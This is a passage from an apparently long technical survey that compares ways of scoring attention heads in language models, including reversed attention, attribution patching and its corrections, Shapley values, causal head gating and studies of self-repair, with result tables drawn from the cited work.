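This is the average that the softmax derivative subtracts. To first order, $m_i$ measures how much the head's current output contributes to the loss, while row $i$ of $R$ measures how much the loss would change if the head redistributed its attention. A head can have a large value for one and a value near zero for the other.

*Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) describes a similar score from earlier work that multiplies attention weights by their gradients. These products sum to the mask score over the whole matrix. The paper's own score for a head multiplies the norms of the gradients of its query, key and value weights. The query and key gradients both come from $R$, so this score is partly related to reversed attention.

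### The blind spot for saturated heads

If $E = (-1, 2, 0)$ as in the earlier example, but the head already gives almost all its attention to the first token, with $A = (0.998, 0.001, 0.001)$, the weighted average is −0.996. $R$ before scaling is then roughly (−0.0040, 0.0030, 0.0010).

| Attention weights | Norm of $R$ before scaling | Output times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.67 | −0.3 |
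| (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) | 0.005 | −0.996 |

The reversed attention score is about 130 times smaller, although the head's contribution has more than tripled. Replacing the head's output with zero would raise the loss by an estimated 0.996. A head with a fixed, saturated pattern can therefore rank near the bottom even if the model depends on it.

The head still receives a gradient through its values. Agarwal and colleagues show that the gradient reaching a token's value is the sum of the error signals from the positions that attend to it, weighted by their attention. In the saturated example, the first token's value receives 99.8% of the error signal. Reversed attention doesn't capture this because it measures only where the head attends. What the head passes on affects the score only through its effect on where the head attends.

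A head can also get a low score without being saturated. In the GIM example, the two equally useful tokens would give a row of $R$ close to zero. More generally, $R$ is zero when no small change in the head's attention would help. This could be true of an idle head or of one that training has already fitted perfectly to its job.

Guo and Sheridan's score has the same problem when attention is saturated. The query and key gradients shrink towards zero, and because the score is a product, it shrinks too, however large the value gradient is. Even so, they pruned BERT to about 20% of its heads, recomputing the scores after each removal, and accuracy fell only from 96.82% to 90.08%. Their method also preserved accuracy better than pruning by attention entropy, which treats heads with concentrated attention as important. So many heads with concentrated attention may be dispensable in these models,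 and ranking them low might do little harm.

The nearest real example in Katz and Wolf's paper comes from OPT-350m. The head with the 11th-largest norm had an almost empty reversed attention map when drawn on the same colour scale as the top head. Its forward attention went only to the first token, a common pattern called an attention sink. Katz and Wolf suggest that a head shows this pattern when the prompt doesn't activate its function. They may be right about this head, but the empty map alone isn't enough evidence, because an essential head with saturated attention would produce the same result.

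Reversed attention may underrate the heads in GPT-2 small that copy information from each token to the next. If such a head gives nearly all its attention to the previous token on every prompt, averaging over more prompts won't raise its score. To check, one could compute the mask score from the same backward pass and look for heads that score high on it but low on reversed attention.

### Which loss to send backwards

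Reversed attention requires choosing a target and a loss instead of a corrupted prompt. This choice is usually easier, but it can still affect the ranking.

The ordinary training loss is the negative log-probability of the target. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens and gives the right one a probability $p$. The gradient of the loss is then the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by $-(1-p)$. This multiplier has size 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5. If the logit difference were equally sensitive to a head on both prompts, the head's norm would be 50 times larger on the uncertain one. An average over prompts therefore depends mainly on those where the model is unsure or wrong, which is odd for a score meant to find the heads that contribute to a correct answer.

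Research on translation provides evidence that the loss matters. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied sentences where the right word, often a pronoun, depends on earlier context. They computed the gradient on the attention weights after the softmax, which corresponds to $E$, for specified pairs such as a pronoun and the noun it refers to. Then they set a head's attention to the relevant token to 99% and measured the change in the model's accuracy.

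Average precision measures how well each loss ranks the combinations of head and token pair. It is 1 if all the combinations that improve accuracy come first. With the ordinary loss on the right word, average precision was below 0.04 in six of seven settings. With a loss that compares the right word with the strongest wrong alternative, average precision was between 0.45 and 0.68 in all seven. The ordinary loss probably does badly because it rewards any head that makes the right word more likely, even if the head also makes the wrong pronoun more likely.

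These results don't transfer directly to reversed attention. Maka and colleagues kept the signs of the gradients and looked for heads that could improve the model. Their gradient also lacks the factor $A_{ij}$ that makes $R$ vanish for saturated heads. But the derivation of $R$ works for any number computed from the output, so a researcher could use the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. This would require a wrong answer to compare against, but still no corrupted prompt.

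Maka and colleagues also tested the approach on indirect object identification in EuroLLM 1.7B, a multilingual model, using the log-probability version of the comparison. The gradients had a Pearson correlation of 0.67 with the measured changes in logit difference. The top 3% of the ranking contained the 37 largest improvements, each of which added more than 0.60 to an original difference of 5.26. So a gradient on attention can predict the effect of a large change in attention reasonably well, at least when researchers specify which tokens to look at.

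The same study gives a reason to be cautious about maps from a single prompt. When Maka and colleagues varied the attention of selected heads from 0.01 to 0.99, the gradients for individual examples changed sign, while the total over all examples moved steadily in one direction. The Italy and France maps come from single prompts, so they show only which small change would help at the model's current attention weights.

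### Attention patching

If $R$ really shows where a head should attend, adding it to the head's attention should improve the model's answers. Katz and Wolf test this with a method they call attention patching. (Maka and colleagues use the same name for copying a head's attention matrix from one prompt to another.) It works as follows:

1. Compute $R$ for every head on 25 training examples, without updating the model's weights.
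2. Average the matrices for each head.
3. On each test example, multiply the averages by a fixed number and add them to the attention matrices of all the heads.

The fixed number was −30, and its negative sign fits the interpretation of the signs above. All the examples must have the same length and format so that each entry refers to the same position in the prompt. For comparison, Katz and Wolf also added the average forward attention.

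The largest gain was on a task that asks for a word with its first letter capitalised. With no worked examples in the prompt, adding reversed attention raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0.00 to 0.94, close to the 0.99 the unpatched model achieves with ten examples. Adding forward attention left accuracy at 0.00. On antonyms with one worked example, accuracy was 0.18 for the unpatched model, 0.43 with forward attention and 0.56 with reversed attention. With no examples, reversed attention raised antonym accuracy only to 0.08, and accuracy on naming the country of a landmark stayed at 0.00.

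The tasks on which the method succeeded may be easier than they look. GPT-2 XL's accuracy at choosing the middle of three words rose from 0.46 to 1.00 with no examples. The prompts are all the same length, so the middle word is probably in the same position in most of them, and a single averaged map can direct attention there. Capitalising a word also requires little more than finding it in the prompt. Redirecting attention may help much less when the answer has to come from the model's stored knowledge.

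Unless something clips them, the patched attention weights can also fall below zero or rise above one, which the softmax never allows. Each row of the patched matrix still sums to one, because the rows of $R$ sum to zero.

Katz and Wolf describe their implementation of this experiment as specific to the prompt format, report that full gradient descent works better, and present the results only as a check that reversed attention reflects the attention the model would need. They also say that other methods, particularly ones based on gradients, might rank heads as well or better. Attention patching changes every head at once, so it doesn't test the ranking. It supports the direction of the changes in $R$, but a head could have an accurate map and still have a norm that greatly understates its importance.

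## The case for scoring heads together

Activation patching, gradient estimates and reversed attention score each head while leaving the other heads unchanged. Researchers who favour joint scoring object that heads can substitute for or counteract one another, so a head's score depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

### An example with two heads

Suppose that either of two heads can supply the answer. Let $a$ be 1 if the first head is working and 0 if a researcher has removed it, and define $b$ in the same way for the second head. The metric is

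$$M = 1-(1-a)(1-b)$$

which is the earlier toy metric $u+v-uv$ in another form. It is zero only when both heads are gone.

In the intact model, $a=b=1$ and $M=1$. Removing either head alone leaves $M$ at 1. The gradients $\partial M/\partial a = 1-b$ and $\partial M/\partial b = 1-a$ are both zero, so attribution patching also gives each head a score of zero. But removing both heads takes $M$ to 0, and restoring either one brings it back to 1.

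The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, handles this by adding the heads one at a time in every possible order and scoring each head by the average rise in the metric when it is added. Whichever of the two heads is added first raises the metric by 1 and the other raises it by 0, so each head scores a half.

| Score | First head | Second head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one head from the intact model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
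| Gradient in the intact model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore one head when both are gone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the true joint effect of 1. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) lists this property, called efficiency, as one of four that only the Shapley value satisfies together. Another is symmetry, which gives interchangeable heads equal scores. Here, those two properties are enough to give each head a score of one half. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) that scores from removing one item at a time can't be Shapley values except in a degenerate case.

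Like joint integrated gradients, the Shapley value also gives each head half the credit when both heads are needed. Telling whether two heads are substitutes or partners therefore requires comparing the effect of removing them with the effect of restoring them.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measure that difference for real heads in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Their interaction effect is a head's noising score minus its denoising score, which is 0 − 1 = −1 in the two-head example.

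How much this matters depends heavily on the prompts. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the noising and denoising scores was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was as low as 0.15. On a grammar task where the corrupted prompt changed one word between singular and plural, the correlation was 0.996. So joint scoring probably adds little when the two prompts are nearly identical, but a lot otherwise.

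### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known substitutes are the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. After removing the three name movers, Wang and colleagues identified the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the answer. Only four of these had behaved much like name movers in the intact model. Of the other four, two had attended equally to both names, one had favoured the repeated name, and one had seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

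Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it. They removed one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and compared the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred token with how far that logit fell without the layer. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to fall by more because later layers also lose an input.

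This happened because later layers changed their outputs. Another attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally suppress the preferred token suppressed it less. At middle layers, these two changes together produced the 70% recovery mentioned earlier. These experiments removed whole layers, so they don't identify the heads responsible.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed heads one at a time from Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, the model partly compensated for the removal (self-repair), but the logits still changed by a small, noticeable amount.

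One-at-a-time scores are much worse at finding the backups. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

Their method scores a head by how much its ablation effect grows once the name movers are gone. In the two-head example, removing the second head costs nothing while the first is working and 1 when it isn't, so the second head scores 1. They tested how well several scores separated the eight backups from the other 133 candidate heads, using the probability that a random backup outranks a random non-backup (0.5 is chance):

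| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| Removing one head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 |
| Growth after removing the name movers | 0.941 |

When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the growth score fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right heads. The method's main limitation is that someone must already know which heads those are. The comparison also somewhat favors the method, because Wang's team had originally chosen the backups by their influence after the same removal.

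Redundancy can also occur inside a single head, as in the attention self-repair that Edin and colleagues describe. In their example, the attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two attention scores leaves the head's output at 1, but removing both changes it to 0. An earlier head that influences only one of those scores will therefore look unimportant.

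Some behaviours seem to have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that handle animacy from the graphs of four models and searched the remaining connections for a replacement. The best candidates reproduced almost none of the behaviour. However, the search may have missed a backup because it used EAP-IG, which scores connections with integrated gradients. In the intact GPT-2 small, EAP-IG had found the backup name movers with a probability of only 0.581. The search could also have missed a backup spread over a great many connections.

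### Opposition that looks like repair

A model can appear to compensate for a removed head even if no other component takes over the head's function. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head lowers the logit difference by only 0.3, because the later component's subtraction disappears too. Someone who knew what the head wrote, but not about the later component, would expect a drop of 1.0 and conclude that the model had compensated for 70% of it.

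Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is what self-repair usually is. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict, and varied the strength $\lambda$ of those neurons' signal. At $\lambda=1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it doesn't distinguish true from false, and at −1 it is reversed. They then measured the contribution $E$ of each later component:

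$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. A component with negative $\gamma$ is what they call a counterweight.

The lines fitted at three strengths were fairly straight, whereas a backup that switched on only in an emergency would give a flat line with a bend. The fitted lines predicted the contributions at strengths left out of the fit with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. On indirect object identification, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

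The main study covers only one task and only components whose outputs relate to words for truth and falsity, so its proportion of counterweights may be unusual. Most of these components were units smaller than heads, such as neurons.

The two accounts can have the same consequence for ranking. A component with own = 0.4 and $\gamma$ = −0.4 contributes 0 in the intact model and 0.4 once the signal is gone. Although its response is linear, a score from the intact model would miss it, just as it would miss a dormant backup. The difference between the accounts matters when a component already opposes the answer in the intact model. Removing that component raises the metric, so a one-at-a-time ranking that keeps signs will identify it.

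### From Shapley values to learned gates

*Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies the Shapley value to the heads of multilingual models to remove those that interfere with a language. It defines the value of a set of heads as the model's performance with only those heads switched on, minus its performance with all heads switched off.

An exact calculation must evaluate every possible set of heads, and GPT-2 small has $2^{144}$ of them, or about $2\times10^{43}$. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) therefore samples random orders in which to remove heads. The method stops following an order once fewer than half of the heads remain, and it stops sampling a head once its estimated value is clearly above or below zero. This efficiently shows whether a head helps or hurts, but leaves the ranking of the helpful heads less certain.

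Learned gates avoid enumerating combinations of heads. Voita and colleagues used them in 2019 to prune heads from a small transformer. The mask variables in Michel and colleagues' gradient score are also gates, but that score uses only the slope of the loss when every gate is set to 1. Training can move a learned gate all the way to 0, and because all the gates are trained at once, each one adjusts to the others.

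### How causal head gating works

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, turned learned gates into a way of classifying heads. They freeze the model's weights and multiply each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1. Then they adjust all the gates to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term rewards gates that make the right text $y$ more probable after the prompt $x$. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid, clipped so that the first term stays dominant. It is large and positive for a gate near 1 and large and negative for a gate near 0. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the signal strength above.)

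The second term is there because a gate near 1 is ambiguous. The head may be important, or it may have no effect on the text, in which case nothing pushes its gate away from wherever it started. The procedure resolves this with two opposite fits:

1. Fit the gates with $\lambda=0$ to get a common starting point.
2. From there, fit them with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes gates up. Call the result $G^+$.
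3. From the same starting point, fit them with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes gates down. Call the result $G^-$.
4. Compare the two values for each head.

| Label | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | low | low | $1-G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ |

A facilitating head stays on even under pressure to switch it off, an interfering head stays off even under pressure to switch it on, and an irrelevant head follows the pressure in either direction.

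In the two-head example, the upward fit leaves both gates at 1. The downward fit starts to close both, but the pull keeping the first gate open is proportional to $1-b$, so it strengthens as the second gate closes. One gate ends near 0 and the other near 1, and tiny differences at the start determine which. The method labels one head facilitating and the other irrelevant, and another run may swap the labels. If each outcome is equally likely, a head's average facilitation score over many runs is about a half, the same as its Shapley value in this example.

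### Several sets of heads that each suffice

Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B with and without instruction tuning, and Llama-3.2-1B. They used math problems from OpenMathInstruct2, syntax questions from BIG-Bench and everyday reasoning questions from CommonsenseQA, and repeated every fit with 10 random seeds.

For syntax, 25.6% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5, and 63.0% had an irrelevance score of at least 0.5. The figures for common sense were similar. For mathematics, 52.6% of heads were facilitating and 39.0% were irrelevant, perhaps because the model has to write out several steps of reasoning.

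But the facilitating heads changed a great deal from seed to seed. In Llama-3.1-8B the percentages were:

| Task | Facilitating on every seed | Facilitating on at least one seed |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

For syntax, about 14 of the model's 1,024 heads qualify on every seed, and about 700 qualify on at least one. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sparse sets of heads that overlap little, and that each set is enough for the task.

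Redundancy could easily give a model many equally small faithful sets. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that when any one connection in a group is enough, a smallest faithful set needs only one connection from that group. A model with ten such groups of two connections each would have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, equally small faithful sets.

### Objections to fitted gates

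The variation between seeds seems to come from different selections within a limited pool of heads, not just from unreliable fits. If a random 25.6% of heads were facilitating on each seed, about 95% would be facilitating on at least one of the ten seeds. For syntax, the actual figure was between 68% and 73% in all four models, so roughly 30% of heads were not facilitating on any seed.

Because results vary between fits, a single fit isn't enough to rank heads. When Nam and colleagues compare gating with causal mediation, they take each head's highest facilitation score over 10 or 20 fits. The maximum catches heads that belong to any of the sets, but it can only rise with more fits, and across the three tasks 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering on at least one seed. An average seems better for ranking, because it separates heads that appear in nearly every set from those that appear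 in only one.

The strength of the regularisation also affects the labels. The downward pressure penalises open gates, so a head that helps only slightly may count as facilitating when the penalty is weak and irrelevant when it is stronger. Clipping limits this effect but can't remove it. Nam and colleagues also report that the two fits occasionally diverge, which they think may reflect more complicated interactions between heads.

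More seriously, the fitted set may not be the one the model normally uses. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical parallel circuits, each sufficient to give the answer. A method that finds only one can explain the model's answers faithfully, but it misses the other circuit, which the model also runs. Gating that pushes gates towards closing is likely to discard one of the two. Because the gates are fitted to maximise the probability of the right text, they can also improve the model's performance on the task by closing heads that interfere, even though a circuit is supposed to reproduce the original model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

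Nam and colleagues tested the labels by switching heads on and off in order of their scores. Switching off facilitating heads lowered the probability of the right text, switching off irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and switching off interfering heads raised it. This is good evidence that the labels predict what heads do in the gated model, but weaker evidence about the intact model, because the test started from the gates in $G^+$, with the interfering heads already suppressed. Combining the sets from many seeds and applying Wang's completeness test to the result could give better evidence about the intact model.

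Joint scores also don't explain what a head does, as Nam and colleagues acknowledge. A head that works out the task from examples and a head that produces the answer both count as facilitating. Their partial remedy is to fit one set of gates that preserves performance on one version of a task while destroying it on another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \mathcal{L}(\text{version to keep}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{version to forget})$$

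They used prompts that either gave worked examples or stated the task in words with a single example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was turning singular nouns into plurals, gates fitted to make the model fail on instruction prompts cut accuracy on those prompts from 98% to 0%, while accuracy with worked examples fell only from 98% to 92%. Gates fitted to do the reverse were less selective, cutting accuracy from 98% to 0% with worked examples and from 98% to 21% with instructions. Some heads therefore seem to be used for both kinds of prompt. Finding out what those heads compute would take patching experiments with prompts designed for the purpose.

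## How closely gradient rankings match patching on language tasks

Joint scores don't measure the effect of patching one head, so they can't show whether a method that needs less compute would rank heads the same way patching does. Attribution patching and most of its corrections estimate that effect, so their rankings can be compared directly with patching's. On IOI, gradient estimates find most of the heads that patching ranks highest. They do less well on Greater-Than and much less well on factual recall, at least when researchers rank the heads separately for each prompt.

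### How many patches it takes to find the top components

Kramár and colleagues published the first systematic comparison in 2024, using Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how much work a gradient ranking saves someone who wants to confirm the *K* largest effects:

1. Patch every component to find the true effects.
2. Rank the components by their gradient estimates.
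3. Go down that ranking, patching each component in turn, until all *K* of the truly largest have turned up.
4. Count the forward passes, including those spent on the estimates.

A perfect ranking would need only *K* patches, but one badly underestimated component can greatly prolong the search. Kramár and colleagues therefore also measured the work needed to find 90% of the largest effects. This target was much easier to reach in Pythia-12B, which shows that only a small minority of components were badly ranked.

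These tests treated attention queries, keys, values and outputs as separate components, and the severe misses were mainly the queries and keys that the query-key fix corrects. GradDrop added little to that fix on the prompt about a city and its country. Most of the severe misses were not in outputs, which is fairly good news for anyone ranking heads by their outputs.

Much of the evidence comes from single pairs of prompts, because measuring the true effects over many pairs takes many patches. But Kramár and colleagues also tested 120 pairs of IOI sentences built from six names, and attribution patching still did well. They then looked for large effects outside the 1,024 components ranked highest by AtP*, which combines the two fixes. They found one on a single prompt pair, and none when they averaged over many pairs.

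This kind of recall measures whether the important components rank near the top, but not whether their order or estimated effect sizes are correct.

### The error on the five most important heads

Zhang and Wang measured the size of the estimation errors for whole heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure, the top-5 relative error, is the average absolute error for the five heads with the largest patching effects, divided by the range of patching effects across all heads. If the patching effects run from −0.2 to 0.8, an error of 18% means the estimates for the top five heads are off by 0.18 on average.

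The table shows this error and two measures of how well the rankings agree, both for plain attribution patching. Top-5 overlap is the share of the top five heads under patching that are also in the gradient method's top five. Kendall's tau compares the full rankings, and is 1 if their orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Model and task | Error, attribution patching | Error, five-step correction | Top-5 overlap | Kendall's tau |
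|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 3.0% | 87.6% | 0.57 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 18.0% | 81.6% | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 3.5% | 77.6% | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 23.3% | 69.5% | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 40.7% | 47.3% | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 48.7% | 46.2% | not given |

On IOI, attribution patching had an error of between 15% and 22% in all five models tested, and the error didn't grow steadily with model size. The five-step second-order correction reduced the error to below 7% in four of them. Results varied more on Greater-Than, where the correction reduced the error from 19.5% to 6.5% in Llama-3.1-8B but only from 35.7% to 21.5% in Pythia-410M.

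Zhang and Wang claim in their introduction that error falls by up to 82% at larger scale, which matches the drop from 19.8% to 3.5% for Llama-3.1-8B on IOI. They also write that a single correction step cuts the top-5 error on attention heads by 72% to 90%, but this is inconsistent with their main table. In that table, the single-step reductions on IOI range from 34% to 62%, excluding Pythia-410M, where the error more than doubled. On factual recall, they range from 4% to 17%.

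The figures of 72% to 90% elsewhere in the paper are reductions in the median error over all heads. That median was already small, and the correction reduced it from 5.1% to 1.3% in GPT-2 small. The gradient estimate is therefore quite good for a typical head even without the correction, but the errors are much larger for the few heads that a researcher most wants to know about.

### Why factual recall hardly improves

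In the five models tested on factual recall, attribution patching had a top-5 error of 42% to 69%. After the five-step correction, the error was still 32% to 64%.

One explanation is that the metric is too nonlinear along the path of the patch for five steps to approximate it well. Integrated gradients converges on the patching effect when applied to one head at a time, and its results are evidence against this explanation.

 

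On factual recall, integrated gradients with ten points per head left a large error, within half a percentage point of the five-step correction's error in all three models where both were run. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the error rose from 17.3% to 18.5% when the number of points increased from 10 to 35.

When two methods that should both converge on the measured effect stop at the same distance from it, the remaining error may come from something other than curvature. For example, the patches and the gradients might have covered different token positions. One check would be to increase the number of points for a few of the worst heads until the estimate stops changing, then compare it with the patching result.

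The corrupted prompts are another possible cause. For IOI, Zhang and Wang swapped names, but for factual recall and Greater-Than they replaced the token at position 3 with a random one from the vocabulary. In a factual prompt, this may or may not replace the subject. In "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", position 3 is "lasted" or "from", depending on where the count starts, and the year stays the same. A patch would then measure how heads respond to a garbled word rather than how they compare years. However, a note to the main table implies that they changed the year itself, which conflicts with this description. The same note rules out Greater-Than on Gemma because its tokenizer splits two-digit numbers, yet the table reports an error for Gemma-2-2B that falls from 7.4% to 0.6%, so that result is best set aside.

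A smaller test used more natural prompt changes, such as replacing "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "The Colosseum is located in". A single correction step reduced the average error over all heads by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M. With random tokens, the reduction in top-5 error for Pythia-410M was only 4%, but the prompts and the error measure both differed, so either or both could explain the gap.

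### A good top set and a mediocre full ranking

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of heads that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For attribution patching, tau ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on IOI to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall. If ties are ignored, the two methods ordered about 68% of pairs the same way in the first case and 86% in the second. A single correction step never changed tau by more than 0.015.

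These values are a poor measure of agreement at the top of the ranking. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, of which 20 have large effects and 980 have effects close to zero. A gradient method ranks the 20 first, in the correct order, but orders the rest at random. Pairs within the 980 make up 96% of all pairs, so tau is only about 0.04, even though the method identifies the important heads perfectly.

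Tau can also be high when the top-ranked heads differ. If a ranking is perfect except that it puts the ten most important heads at positions 101 to 110, the top-ten lists have no heads in common, but tau is 0.996. In the table above, Gemma-2-2B on factual recall has the highest tau and nearly the lowest top-5 overlap.

Part of that contrast comes from averaging. Zhang and Wang computed tau from scores averaged over all prompts, but the overlaps must be averages over separate prompts, because two lists of five heads can only overlap by a multiple of 20%. Gradient estimates can therefore give a poor list for one factual prompt and a much better one for the whole task.

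GPT-2 small on IOI shows what a good averaged ranking still gets wrong. Over 50 prompts, the overlap between the top heads by attribution patching and the top heads by activation patching was:

| Length of list | Attribution patching | After one correction step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 90% |
| 15 | 93% | 100% |
| 20 | 95% | 100% |
| 26 | 96% | 100% |

In the three longer lists, 93% means 14 heads out of 15, 95% means 19 out of 20, and 96% means 25 out of 26. The missing head is 4.11 each time, because attribution patching ranks it 27th instead of 7th. The correction moves it to 12th, which completes those lists but still leaves it out of the top ten.

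The top 20 leaves out one of the most important heads in the model for this task. Zhang and Wang suggest that attribution patching tends to underestimate heads whose clean outputs are large, because swapping the names changes those outputs a lot.

In another of their tables, attribution patching's top ten gets a perfect score on the same task, on a measure that weights higher positions more heavily. A list without head 4.11 couldn't get a perfect score, so the two tables probably come from different runs.

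Zhang and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B that smaller errors don't guarantee a better ranking. In one IOI setting, patching the heads with the largest gradient estimates recovered 99.2% of the ten largest effects. A learned method for choosing which heads to patch reduced the average error by 11% but recovered only 97.0%.

### Circuits of connections

Some researchers evaluate gradient scores by the circuit those scores produce, which is a set of connections between components that should perform the task by itself. Syed and colleagues, for instance, reported that attribution patching was better than automated circuit discovery, a search that patches connections one by one, at recovering the connections human researchers had identified. They compared both methods against the human circuit, so their result doesn't show that the gradient scores matched patching scores.

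The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, tests the circuits directly. It measures the model's performance with only the highest-scoring connections kept, at a series of circuit sizes. Its two main scores are CPR, the area under the curve of recovered performance (higher is better), and CMD, which measures how far the circuit's behaviour departs from the full model's (lower is better).

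Zhang and Wang ran MIB's evaluation on six combinations of model and task. For IOI, the scores (CPR first, then CMD) were:

| Model | Plain gradient | Joint integrated gradients | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.19, 0.035 | 1.83, 0.032 | 2.24, 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27, 0.041 | 1.64, 0.019 | 1.76, 0.018 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.28, 0.045 | 3.29, 0.054 | 2.15, 0.054 |

A CPR above 1 means that the circuits, averaged over the different sizes, outperform the full model, presumably because they leave out connections that work against the right answer. A high CPR alone is therefore not evidence of a faithful circuit. In Gemma-2-2B, joint integrated gradients more than doubled the CPR of the plain gradient, but the resulting circuits behaved less like the full model. Joint integrated gradients improved CPR in all six combinations but improved CMD in only three. The five-step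 correction beat both other methods on both scores in every combination except Gemma-2-2B on IOI.

Better estimates of single effects therefore usually led to better circuits in these runs. But GIM, which modifies the backward pass, did well when Edin and colleagues removed components cumulatively, even though it estimated the effects of single heads less accurately than plain attribution patching. When Zhang and Wang compared both methods with patching one head at a time, GIM's top-5 error was significantly higher on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, GIM's error was 55% and attribution patching's was 18%. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, GIM found 24% of the top five heads and attribution patching found 46%.

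This is probably because GIM credits components for their joint effect, which helps when choosing a set to keep but not when predicting the effect of a single patch. The MIB runs didn't include GIM, so they provide no direct circuit-level comparison.

GIM's disadvantage also depends on which heads are included. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, its error over all attention heads was 2.6%, compared with 4.4% for attribution patching. GIM seems to improve the estimates for ordinary heads but distort those for the most important ones.

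### Stability across prompts and settings

A ranking that changes with every new sample of prompts is of limited use. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2026) analysed the variance of EAP-IG, the version of joint integrated gradients that scores connections. According to Zhang and Wang, the analysis showed that EAP-IG is unstable when the prompts and the method's settings vary.

The accuracy of plain attribution patching also depends on the model and the replacement values, and the values that work best in one model may not work best in another. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the median error was 4.9% when the replacement values came from other prompts and 13.2% when they were zero. In Pythia-410M, values from other prompts gave the larger error, 13.3% compared with 9.4% for zero.

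Differences between models can be even larger. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two kinds of patching on whole layers of models that control robots.

In GR00T N1.7, the effects estimated by attribution patching and those measured by actual patching had a Spearman correlation of 0.97. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted that changing the directions in an instruction would have the largest positive effect of any change, but the measured effect was negative. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* concludes that agreement in one architecture shouldn't be assumed to carry over to others. However, these tests patched whole layers, which suit a linear estimate less well than heads do.

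Two gradient rankings from different samples of prompts could agree almost perfectly and still put the same important head in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues found that on some tasks a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. In a small demonstration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and errors on one set of prompts closely predicted errors on another. Averaging over more prompts removes random variation, but it can't remove an error that goes in the same direction every time.

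Recurring errors distort a ranking less if all heads share them. After averaging over prompts, most of the error in Zhang and colleagues' two models had the same sign across heads. A few heads, such as head 4.11, have much larger errors than the rest, and these errors distort the ranking.

### What would settle the disagreement

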